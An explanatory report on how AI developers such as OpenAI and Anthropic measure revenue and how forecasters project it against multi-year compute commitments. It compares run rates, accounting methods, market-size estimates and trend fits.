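# Forecasting AI developers' revenue and the compute it has to pay for

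## What AI developers earn and what the money must cover

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. The two with the largest revenue are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both had very little revenue before 2023, but together they booked about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. They need compute, or computing power from specialized chips in large data centers, to train models and run them for customers. They contract for much of it years ahead, in amounts they could pay for only if their businesses grew far larger. To predict whether that will happen, forecasters mainly either estimate the size of a market and the share a company will win, or project future revenue from past growth. Both methods start from revenue reports, which use several incompatible measures.

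AI developers earn most of their money from subscriptions and usage fees. A business that builds Claude into its own software pays for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. Such fees from business customers made up about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users and gets about half its revenue from businesses, according to *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's. OpenAI also sells advertising, which is still a small part of its revenue.

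### Run rate and recognized revenue

Recognized revenue is what a company books for a past quarter or year under accounting rules. The company books it as it delivers the service, so a customer who pays $240 in January for a year's subscription adds $20 a month. Run rate, or annualized revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so a company with $1 billion in revenue in March has a run rate of $12 billion, whatever it earned in other months. No accounting rule sets the period to scale up. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may use a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its method.

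For a company that grows slowly the choice of measure hardly matters. Suppose instead that a developer's run rate triples over a year, at a constant rate of growth, from $10 billion to $30 billion. Its recognized revenue for the year is the area under that curve:

$10 billion × (3 − 1) / ln 3 ≈ $18.2 billion

On December 31 the company can truthfully report either $18 billion in revenue for the year or a run rate of $30 billion. Over the next year it will bring in $30 billion if growth stops that night, or about $55 billion if revenue triples again. The run rate is therefore a much better starting point for a forecast, but it overstates what the company has already earned by about 65%.

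The gap between Anthropic's year-end run rate and its recognized revenue was even wider in 2025. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during the year. Recognized revenue was $4.6 billion, according to the share prospectus cited in IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Growth at a constant percentage rate would have produced only about $3.6 billion. Either revenue was above the level implied by constant growth for part of the year, or the round numbers in the press were somewhat off.

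Annualized revenue also depends on the period used. OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized, but its run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion. These figures are consistent with each other, and with the run rate of just over $40 billion that You and Bye gave in August, if monthly revenue was roughly $2.5 billion in July, $3.3 billion in August and $4.2 billion in September. These monthly figures are reconstructed from rounded numbers, but they suggest that much of a quarter's growth can come within a few weeks.

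### Gross and net booking

Cloud companies also sell the developers' models on their own platforms and keep a cut. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the accounting with a $100 sale. Anthropic uses gross booking, recording the customer's full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share on certain partner sales, which is called net booking. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on how each company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

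Suppose a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $20 (an illustrative figure). Anthropic would report $100 in revenue and OpenAI $80, though each keeps $80. If each spends another $60 on the sale, each makes $20, which is a 20% margin on Anthropic's books and a 25% margin on OpenAI's. Booking revenue gross, as Anthropic does, makes a company look larger and less profitable per dollar of sales, but it doesn't change how much money is available for compute.

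In September 2026 Axios and other outlets reported that OpenAI's revenue run rate had reached $70 billion. On October 8 Mills reported that it was $50 billion, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) carried the same correction. The first figure was 40% higher because it came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, as investors wanted to compare the two companies directly.

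*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some observers took the correction as an admission of weakness. OpenAI had lost no sales or cash, but its growth rate was easy to overstate. Comparing the $70 billion with August's $40 billion gave growth of 75% in about a month, whereas the like-for-like figure was nearer 25%.

Anthropic booked $17.0 billion in the third quarter, 70% more than OpenAI's $10 billion. If the 40% adjustment held for the whole quarter, OpenAI's figure on Anthropic's basis would be about $14 billion, and Anthropic's lead would shrink to around 20%. This conversion is rough because the share of sales through partners may have changed from month to month.

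### The revenue record

The table below gives the main figures since 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, collected most of the run rates up to March 2025 from press reports. Most later ones come from You and Bye, who also write for Epoch AI. InterCapital, an investment firm, gives Anthropic's run rates for January 2024 and May 2026. The figures for Anthropic's recognized revenue come from its prospectus and the amended version described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI is privately held, and its figures reach the public through leaks and investor documents. The figure for its 2025 revenue comes from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors.

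| Date or period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | $210 million, run rate | – |
| Full year 2023 | about $1 billion, recognized (press reports) | $41 million, recognized |
| October 2023 | $1.3 billion, run rate | $100 million, run rate |
| Turn of 2023–24 | $1.6 billion, run rate | $87 million, run rate |
| September 2024 | $4 billion, run rate | – |
| Full year 2024 | – | $386 million, recognized |
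| End of 2024 | about $5.5 billion, run rate* | $1 billion, run rate |
| March 2025 | – | $1.4 billion, run rate |
| August 2025 | $13 billion, run rate | – |
| Full year 2025 | $13.07 billion, recognized | $4.6 billion, recognized |
| End of 2025 | about $21 billion, run rate* | $9 billion, run rate |
| January–March 2026 | – | $4.7 billion, recognized |
| Late May 2026 | – | $47 billion, run rate |
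| April–June 2026 | about $6.7 billion, recognized | $11.6 billion, recognized |
| End of July (Anthropic), August (OpenAI) 2026 | over $40 billion, run rate | $65 billion, run rate |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion, recognized | $17.0 billion, recognized |
| End of September 2026 | about $50 billion, run rate | – |
| End of November 2026 | about $50 billion, run rate | – |

*Combined run rate of the two companies, from You and Bye, less Anthropic's.

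Some entries appear inconsistent. Anthropic's run rate appears to fall between October 2023 and January 2024, which is unlikely for a company whose revenue rose ninefold from one year to the next. Both figures are supposed to measure the same thing, so one is probably rounded or optimistic. Epoch AI allows for this kind of error in its own estimates by treating a press report of revenue as accurate to within about 30% either way, at 90% confidence. Revenue figures can differ even for a quarter that has already ended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used a reported $16.8 billion for Anthropic's third quarter, and the company filed $16.96 billion days later. For OpenAI's third quarter, the Bloomberg-based report puts revenue at about 2.6 times the year-earlier level, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts it at almost three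 times.

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and had grown another 3.5 times by August 2026, to $105 billion. This total adds Anthropic's gross revenue to OpenAI's net revenue. Growth then slowed. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's recognized revenue rose about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, barely above the run rate it had reportedly reached by the end of July, so most of the 47% increase probably reflects growth before August. OpenAI's run rate was flat between the end of September and the end of November, which left it about 20% below the company's own expectations.

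### What the revenue has to cover

Compute is Anthropic's largest operating expense. AI developers use inference compute to run models for customers, so they need more of it as usage rises. They use R&D compute to train models before selling access to them, and to run many experiments to decide what to train and how. A developer that loses customers can soon cut its inference compute where its contracts allow. Cutting R&D compute saves money now but risks leaving the developer with a worse model to sell next year.

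Published accounts only partly separate these uses. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's cost of revenue for the tokens it served was $2.4 billion, and that it spent another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. These add up to $12.1 billion, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the period at $8.945 billion. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the $9.7 billion covers all research and development spending, including salaries and share awards.

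On that reading, at least $6.5 billion of the $8.9 billion, or nearly three quarters, went to something other than serving paying customers. Most of this would be R&D compute, perhaps with some free usage, and neither report divides it between training and experiments. The cost of serving customers rose 135% over the year while revenue rose about 1,300%. By mid-2026 Anthropic was therefore spending roughly 15 cents on serving for each dollar of sales, down from almost 90 cents a year earlier, and the surplus had to cover research.

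When a developer rents data center capacity, a cloud company pays for the building and for the chips and other equipment, which make up around 80% of a data center's cost according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The developer pays rent and records it as an expense as it uses the capacity. The cloud company risks its chips being worth little once the contract ends, while the developer risks owing rent on capacity it cannot use. A developer that buys its own chips pays for them up front. For example, if it buys $10 billion of chips with a five-year life, it pays the full amount at the start but records an expense of $2 billion a year.

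So far Anthropic has rented almost all of its computing capacity. Its capital spending, meaning purchases of property and equipment, was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. The capacity sits on other companies' balance sheets, and they can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay them (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Capital spending is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic will owe. The rental arrangement is starting to change. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners will secure the sites and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease dedicated capacity from them (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Tully adds that in some cases Anthropic will buy the chips itself.

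Close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The next table compares OpenAI's latest quarter with Anthropic's first half. The periods differ in length, so the margins are easier to compare than the dollar amounts.

| | Anthropic, January–June 2026 | OpenAI, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Total operating costs | $16.98 billion† | about $23.5 billion† |
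| Compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | – |
| Operating result | –$0.69 billion | about –$13.5 billion† |
| Adjusted operating result | +$1.62 billion | –$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted margin | 10% | –109% |
| Cash from operations | +$3.93 billion | – |

†Derived from the other figures. For OpenAI, the adjusted loss plus stock pay.

An "adjusted" figure leaves out certain costs, chiefly the shares the company gives to employees. For OpenAI, those shares came to $2.6 billion in the quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Landymore and others call the $10.9 billion an operating loss without the word "adjusted", which makes the figure look more complete than it is. The margin improved from –150% in the second quarter because revenue grew faster than the loss.

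Reports about Anthropic's first half differ far more, because one measure shows a profit and another shows one of the largest half-year losses on record. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss to an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares gain value, the debt on the company's books grows, and the increase counts as a loss even though the company pays no cash. The operating loss of $0.69 billion excludes that charge, and the adjusted profit excludes stock pay as well. Cash from operations is what customers paid in minus what the company paid out. It is the most useful figure for judging whether Anthropic could pay for its compute in those six months, and it was positive.

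Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. That compute cost nearly as much as all the compute it used in the second quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. Ordering capacity early avoids these higher prices, but the developer may have to pay for it even if demand falls short, and Anthropic has signed for about $895 billion of purchases and leases. A developer therefore has to decide how much compute to order before it knows next year's revenue.

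## Forecasting from the size of the market

A top-down forecast starts from what all customers together could spend and works down to one company:

revenue = market size × share of the market × capture rate

Market size usually means the addressable market, which is all the spending a product could compete for in a year. Forecasters estimate it by surveying buyers, adding up sellers' revenue, or taking a fraction of a large total such as world output. The share is the fraction of that market the company wins. Forecasters base it on the company's present position, similar industries, or judgment, and all three methods involve assumptions about competitors that may not exist yet.

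The capture rate is the fraction of the value a product creates that its seller collects as revenue. If a law firm saves $1,000 of staff time with $100 of Claude usage, Anthropic's capture rate is 10%. If a rival then sells an equally good model for $40 and Anthropic matches the price, the rate falls to 4%, although the model is as useful as before. Forecasters need the capture rate when they measure the market in value created or work done. When they measure it in existing spending, such as software budgets, the money is already some seller's revenue, so the capture rate is 1. Both figures are called "market size", so it is easy to forget which one must be multiplied by the capture rate.

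### Epoch AI's $220 billion

In the third quarter of 2025 OpenAI projected revenue of $100 billion for 2028, up from about $13 billion in 2025. That October Epoch AI made a rough estimate of how much money might be available:

$110 trillion × 20% × 10% × 10% = $220 billion

The calculation starts with the world's yearly output. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that people could do about a third of US work tasks remotely, and it assumed a lower figure, 20%, for the world. That leaves $22 trillion of output from work that an AI model could help with through a computer. A 10% productivity gain on this work would create $2.2 trillion of value a year, and capturing 10% of that value would bring in $220 billion of revenue. The calculation has no separate factor for OpenAI's market share. Epoch AI first assigns the captured 10% to OpenAI, but then expects other companies to compete for the same revenue.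 If the $220 billion belongs to the whole industry, OpenAI would need about 45% of it to reach $100 billion.

Epoch AI calls the productivity and capture figures speculative. To support the capture figure, it mentions an estimate that consumers' benefit from AI, beyond what they pay, is about ten times sellers' revenue, which implies a capture rate of 1/11, or 9%, at least for consumers. The productivity figure has weaker support, since published estimates vary widely and some are negative. The calculation also treats 20% of tasks as 20% of output, but remote-capable jobs tend to pay better than average, so the true share of output could well be higher.

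Each of the last three factors could be half or double its stated value. Halving all three gives $27.5 billion and doubling all three gives $1.76 trillion, which is 64 times as much (4 × 4 × 4). These extremes require all three factors to be off in the same direction. Of the 27 combinations of half, unchanged and double, 19 give a result from $110 billion to $440 billion. If the errors are independent and each factor is typically off by a factor of two, the result is typically off by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. But the errors are probably not independent, because a more capable model would help with more kinds of task and save more time on each, while competition among several such models would lower the capture rate.

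OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $108 billion a year, so the combinations that gave $27.5 billion and $55 billion were too low. The remaining estimates still span a factor of 16.

### Why published market sizes disagree

Many forecasters take the market size from a research firm instead of estimating it themselves. The figures available for 2025 differed by as much as a factor of 40. Dubach (2026) traced the differences between four of them in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*.

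| Source of the 2025 estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, an investment firm | $37 billion | US businesses' spending on generative AI, from a survey of 495 decision-makers |
| Sum of sellers' disclosures | $100–135 billion | Worldwide run rates of model developers, cloud companies and AI software firms |
| IDC, a research firm | $307 billion | Worldwide business spending on AI software, services and the hardware bundled with them |
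| Gartner, a research firm | $1,478 billion | Almost anything sold with AI in it, including chips, servers, phones and PCs |

Gartner's figure is 4.8 times IDC's, partly because it includes $389 billion for phones and PCs with AI features, which IDC leaves out. Gartner's figure also includes $477 billion for AI chips and servers. Without any of this hardware, Gartner's total would still be about $613 billion, twice IDC's, so the two firms must also disagree about which software and services count as AI.

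IDC's figure is in turn 2.5 times Dubach's central estimate of $123 billion for the sellers' sum. IDC includes older kinds of AI, such as software that predicts sales or detects fraud, and generative AI made up only about 17% of its total in 2024. The sellers' sum is 3.3 times Menlo's $37 billion. Menlo counts only US businesses' spending on generative AI over the year. The sellers' sum is worldwide and uses run rates from the end of 2025 and early 2026, which were well above the year's revenue.

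Double counting can inflate a total further. When a cloud company buys chips and rents them out to run AI models, adding the chipmaker's sales to the cloud company's counts some of the money twice. Dubach's sum is $131 billion without chips and would be about $386 billion with them. Resale causes a smaller overlap. About $11 billion of Microsoft's AI run rate also appears in OpenAI's, and about $7 billion of Amazon's also appears in Anthropic's. Removing such overlaps lowers the sum to $123 billion.

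A developer's market share depends on whose estimate of the market is used. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion equals 35% of Menlo's market and 0.9% of Gartner's. Applying the 35% to Gartner's forecast of $2.5 trillion for 2026 would give a revenue forecast of almost $900 billion. Even within Menlo's market, the 35% is misleading, because that market excludes the consumers and foreign businesses who provide much of OpenAI's revenue. Gartner's total is an even poorer guide to what an AI developer can sell, because Gartner assigns only $14.2 billion of its 2025 total, under 1%, to generative AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic alone booked $17.7 billion that year, so Gartner either set the figure too low or counts products such as ChatGPT subscriptions elsewhere.

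### Damodaran and Gurley on Uber

Better data on current spending would not settle whether a new product will stay within it. In June 2014 investors valued the ride-hailing company Uber at $17 billion. Aswath Damodaran (2014), in *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches*, put its value at $5.9 billion. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, took the market to be the world's taxi and limousine trade. He estimated it at $100 billion, half of which was a judgment about countries for which he had no figures. He expected it to grow to $183 billion by 2024, gave Uber a 10% share, and assumed that Uber would keep 20% of each fare and the driver the rest:

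$183 billion × 10% × 20% ≈ $3.7 billion in revenue

The 20% serves as the capture rate here. Damodaran thought the 10% share was optimistic, because cities protected their taxi trades and rivals such as Lyft were copying the service. He calculated that the market would have to be about $300 billion, or Uber's market share at least 20%, to justify the investors' price.

Bill Gurley, an early investor in Uber and a member of its board, replied in *How to Miss by a Mile* (2014), on his blog Above the Crowd. He argued that the old taxi market was the wrong starting point, since people take trips with a cheaper and more convenient service that they would not have taken by taxi. His best evidence came from San Francisco, where Uber's chief executive had said that people used to spend about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines and that Uber's business was already several times that. Gurley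 therefore multiplied Damodaran's market by three to six. He then added part of the cost of owning cars, which he put at $6 trillion a year (one billion cars at $6,000 each), and supposed that services like Uber might take 2.5% to 12.5% of it. The two parts added up to between $450 billion and $1.3 trillion.

Gurley also rejected the 10% market share. He reasoned that one company could dominate because more riders attract more drivers, which shortens waits and lowers prices, and so attracts still more riders. He argued that Damodaran's estimate might be too low by a factor of 25, but he chose that factor first and then calculated the share it would require. Uber would need 56% of the smallest market he considered, or about 20% of the one he thought more likely. The calculation showed that Uber could conceivably be much larger, but not how likely that was.

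Damodaran replied five days later in *Possible, Plausible and Probable* (2014). He accepted that Gurley knew far more about Uber, but thought that Gurley, as an investor and board member, would find it hard not to believe the best about it. He sorted markets by how likely Uber was to win them, and classed car ownership as merely possible, worth $2–3 billion as an option. On market share, he pointed out that a dense network of drivers in New York is of little use to a rider in Miami, so different companies could win different cities. Gurley had accused him of assuming that Uber would not enlarge the market at all, but in *How Do You Value A Company Like Uber?* Damodaran says he had assumed an expansion of about 40%.

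Damodaran's assumptions still gave far too little revenue. Epoch AI lists Uber among the few US companies whose revenue rose from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years, from 2014 to 2017. Its 2017 revenue was more than double what his assumptions gave for 2024. He had revised them by 2016, when a Bloomberg column quoted in NYU Stern's *Professor Aswath Damodaran's blog post on Uber's market share is cited* (2016) reported that he put the taxi market at $125 billion and thought a 40% share possible. This raised Uber's potential fares from $10 billion to $50 billion. Most of the increase came from the larger share, although the argument had centered on where to draw the boundary of the market.

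### From software budgets to the world's wage bill

The AI equivalent of the taxi trade is what businesses already spend on software. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who puts this at almost $1.5 trillion a year outside China. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue equals about 7% of that. Fried also reports that half of the 500 largest US companies pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, and that these payments make up less than 0.1% of those customers' expenses. Bajarin concludes that AI is at an early stage. The figures show that customers could afford to pay much more, but are no reason to expect them to.

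For AI developers, the equivalent of car ownership is the wage bill. *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) discusses a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its addressable market exceeds $30 trillion, a figure that reportedly counts all the work AI models could do. The venture capitalist Alex Brunicki explained the reasoning to Nolan, saying that older software helped people work, whereas a model that writes code or drafts a contract from start to finish competes for the money that would have paid a person. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, put its own addressable market at $28.5 trillion in its share prospectus, and 93% of that was in AI (Fortune, 2026). An analyst told Fortune he had "absolutely no idea" how the company arrived at the figure.

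World output is about $120 trillion. If roughly half of it pays for labor, the world's wage bill is around $60 trillion. An employer has little reason to pay more for AI than for people who could do the same work equally well, so the wage bill caps revenue from replacing existing work. Actual revenue would be far lower, because much of the work is physical and competition among developers would push prices down toward the cost of running the models. If AI does $100 of work for $10, the developer earns $10 and the other $90 goes to the employer or its customers. Gurley's argument applies here too, since people buy more work when it is cheaper. But after a 90% price cut, customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep spending at its old level.

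The next table shows the share of each candidate market that a developer would need to capture to earn $200 billion a year. According to a report carried by Euronext, Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190–200 billion for 2028. The SpaceX figure for business applications comes from *Portents Of Doom* (dshr, 2026).

| Candidate market | Size per year | Share needed for $200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Business software, outside China | $1.5 trillion | 13% |
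| AI products and services (Damodaran) | $3–4 trillion | 5–7% |
| Output from remote-capable work (Epoch AI) | $22 trillion | 0.9% |
| AI applications for businesses (SpaceX) | $22.7 trillion | 0.9% |
| Work that AI could do (Anthropic, reported) | over $30 trillion | under 0.7% |
| World wage bill | about $60 trillion | 0.3% |

People can debate a claimed market share of 13% by looking at what the largest software companies have achieved, but a share of 0.7% sounds modest whatever the company's prospects. The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity* criticizes companies from Uber to Anthropic for widening their claimed markets "until the number stopped constraining anything". Levine (2026), in *SpaceX Investors Can’t Complain*, takes this logic to its end by giving every company's market an upper bound of roughly the world's output, because every company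 sells to people on Earth.

SpaceX's $22.7 trillion is almost the same as the $22 trillion that Epoch AI reached halfway through its calculation. Epoch AI's last two factors then cut that amount to 1% of its size. Applying the same two factors to Anthropic's $30 trillion would give $300 billion for all AI developers together.

Damodaran has criticized the largest estimates of the AI market, though he made a fairly large one himself. In *Separating the wheat from the chaff in financial statements!*, written after SpaceX published its prospectus in May 2026, he put the market for AI products and services at $3–4 trillion. He doubled his target for xAI's revenue to $160 billion, a market share of 4–5%, and cut its expected operating margin from 45% to 25% because of competition and the high cost of delivering AI services. He worried most that SpaceX would overestimate the market and invest to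 match. In August, in *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, he called market size a "gaming tool" for founders, venture capitalists and bankers, and the $22 trillion AI market "fiction". He no longer offered his own figure and instead calculated how much revenue investors were already counting on.

### Ceilings and sums

Damodaran starts from Anthropic's rumored valuation of $2 trillion before its share sale and calculates the revenue needed to justify it. For investors to earn 10% a year, the company would have to be worth about $5.2 trillion in ten years. He assumes that Anthropic will keep 30% of its revenue as after-tax profit, and finds that it would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market takes ten years to mature. Its profit would then be $360 billion, and the company would be worth about 14 times that. If the market takes 15 years to mature, Anthropic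 would need almost $2 trillion in revenue.

Revenue of $1.2 trillion is 80% of what businesses outside China now spend on software. Someone who pays $2 trillion for Anthropic is therefore betting that software spending will grow enormously or that businesses will pay for AI out of wages and other budgets. Either may happen, but a modest share of the current software market would not justify the price.

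Starting from the size of the market also prevents competitors' forecast revenues from adding up to more than the whole market, which can happen when each company is forecast separately. Damodaran values all AI businesses at $5 trillion, which is probably conservative, and finds that with a 20% margin they would need $5 trillion in revenue after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after 15, to justify that value. Both figures exceed the $3–4 trillion market he had estimated in May. If that estimate describes the mature market, investors have paid for more revenue than the market contains, even if each company's price looks defensible by itself.

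The same test works on the developers' own projections. OpenAI's 2025 projection for 2028 and Anthropic's forecast for the same year add up to about $300 billion, over a third more than Epoch AI's $220 billion, even before counting Google or anyone else. Both can come true only if Epoch AI's inputs were too low, which is quite possible, since they were based on the AI products of 2025 and their near-term successors. ION Analytics applies the test to one part of the market. It argues that if most businesses switch to cheaper models, the remaining demand for the most sophisticated ones is probably too small to give Anthropic $200 billion of revenue in 2028.

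A ceiling can also be too high to test a forecast. In January 2024 the Swiss bank UBS raised its forecast of the AI industry's 2027 revenue from $300 billion to $420 billion. It built the figure from separate estimates for infrastructure and for applications and models, then compared it with world output and called it conservative at 0.3–0.4% of the total. The old forecast would have passed the same check, and so would one twice as high.

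Forecasters can check an estimate of total spending against surveys and company accounts, but they have no comparable check on a developer's future share, which depends on products that competitors have not released. Forecasters of smartphone sales missed badly on the shares of individual platforms. In AI, the lead has already changed once, when Anthropic's reported revenue passed OpenAI's in 2026. A forecaster who had assumed that OpenAI would keep its 2025 share would have been wrong about both companies, even with a perfect estimate of the market.

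The formula also doesn't specify when the revenue will arrive. Epoch AI asked how much revenue developers could capture within three years, and noted that the eventual market is much larger. A developer could correctly predict that its customers will one day spend $1 trillion a year and still default on compute contracts due in 2028 if most of those customers don't arrive until 2032.

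## Forecasting by extending past growth

Trend extrapolation predicts when a company's revenue will reach a given level. The forecaster fits a growth rate to past revenue and extends it, without estimating the size of any market. Logarithms simplify this by turning growth by a constant factor into a straight line. For example, revenue of $1 billion, $3 billion, $9 billion and $27 billion in successive years curves steeply upward on an ordinary chart. The base-10 logarithms of those numbers are 0, 0.48, 0.95 and 1.43, which rise by about 0.48 each year.

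A forecaster can work by hand through the few combined run rates that You and Bye give for OpenAI and Anthropic. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each figure, then finds the straight line with the smallest total squared distance from the points.

| Date | Combined run rate | Logarithm of the billions | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | 0.32 | $1.8 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 0.81 | $7.9 billion |
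| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 1.48 | $35 billion |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 2.02 | $87 billion |

The line rises by 0.643 a year. Since 10^0.643 is about 4.4, the fitted growth rate is 4.4× a year, and the forecast for August 2027 is:

$87 billion × 4.4 ≈ $383 billion

A forecaster who starts from the actual $105 billion instead gets $462 billion. Starting from the line makes sense if the latest figure was high by chance, but here growth seems to have sped up. The actual figures lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, as happens when growth accelerates.

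The line still has an R² of 0.99, meaning it accounts for 99% of the variation in the logarithms. When revenue rises fiftyfold, almost any rising line accounts for most of the variation, so a high R² is poor evidence that growth has been steady.

An error in the growth rate compounds. A developer that starts with $10 billion in annual revenue would have $270 billion after three years if revenue grows 3× a year, and $640 billion if it grows 4× a year. The second forecast is 2.4 times the first after three years and 4.2 times after five. An error in the starting revenue does not compound, so a starting figure that is 30% too high makes the forecast for every later year 30% too high. Better data on current revenue therefore improves a long-range forecast much less than a better estimate of growth does.

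### Epoch AI's fits for OpenAI and Anthropic

Early in 2026 Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each company's run rate, starting from the date when it first reported $1 billion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted growth per year | 3.4× | 10× |
| 90% interval | 3.3× to 3.6× | 8× to 12× |
| R² | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Company's own expectation for 2026, as reported | about 2.2× | 4× or less |

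The two lines met at a run rate of about $43 billion in August 2026, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027. In a shorter version of the analysis, Epoch AI called extending recent trends an "aggressive" way to forecast revenue, because such high growth rates often fall as companies get larger.

The date of the crossover is much easier to predict than the amount of revenue. It depends on how much faster Anthropic grows than OpenAI, so a slowdown at both companies changes it fairly little. The companies' own expectations also implied a crossover in 2026 or 2027. However, when applied to the run rates at the end of 2025, the fitted growth rates give a combined $161 billion a year later, while the companies' expectations give at most $82 billion, so a forecaster could predict the crossover correctly and still be wrong about revenue by a factor of two.

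Epoch AI warned that its intervals reflect only statistical noise in the data. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) describes one way to produce such an interval, the bootstrap. A program randomly samples data points from the original set, allowing repeats, and fits a line to the sample. It does this 5,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval. Because every sample comes from past data, the interval cannot account for a future price war or saturated market.

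The interval for OpenAI is far too narrow if taken literally. Growth of 3.3× to 3.6× a year would take OpenAI's run rate from $21 billion at the end of 2025 to between $755 billion and $980 billion at the end of 2028. A few months before the fit, the company itself had projected revenue of $100 billion for 2028.

OpenAI's revenue growth has already slowed more than such an interval would have allowed. Epoch AI found that the company's revenue grew at 13.8× a year from March to December 2023, with a 90% interval of 9.5× to 20×, and at 3.2× a year from then until August 2025. Extending the bottom of that interval from the $2 billion run rate at the end of 2023 would have produced a forecast of about $71 billion for August 2025. The actual figure was $13 billion.

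Epoch AI found this break by comparing the fit of a single line with that of two joined lines. Two lines always fit at least as well, so the test, called the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes each extra parameter. The same kind of test on Anthropic's data in early 2026 favored a break in July 2025 by about seven to one, with growth of 7× a year afterward. The slower rate moved the projected crossover to December 2026. It also cut a three-year projection for Anthropic by almost two thirds, because revenue grows 343-fold in three years at 7× a year and 1,000-fold at 10×. Anthropic's run rate then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a pace of over 80× a year. The test could not have predicted this acceleration, because it only detects changes that have already happened.

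The measured rate of recent growth also depends heavily on which months a forecaster picks. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. The run rate therefore grew at an annualized rate of 1.7× in August and September, 4.9× in October, and 2.4× over all three months.

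Some of this variation comes from how Anthropic measures its run rate. It multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, so a holiday or one busy month has a large effect. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier gives a smoother figure but takes longer to show a slowdown. According to figures from Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, revenue was almost 15 times its year-earlier level in the second quarter and still more than 12 times in the third, while growth from one quarter to the next fell from 2.4× to 1.5×.

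### Adding the two companies together

Part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with a larger rival. When a business moves its spending from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's revenue falls and Anthropic's rises, but their total stays the same. You and Bye therefore prefer to use the companies' combined revenue to measure how fast demand is growing. Errors in press reports may also partly cancel out in the total.

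The next table shows growth over each period, calculated from Epoch AI's run rates. The 2026 figures extend to the end of July for Anthropic and to August for the others.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.8× | 10× | 3.1× |
| 2025 | 3.8× | 9× | 4.7× |
| 2026, annualized | 2.8× | about 30× | 7.5× |

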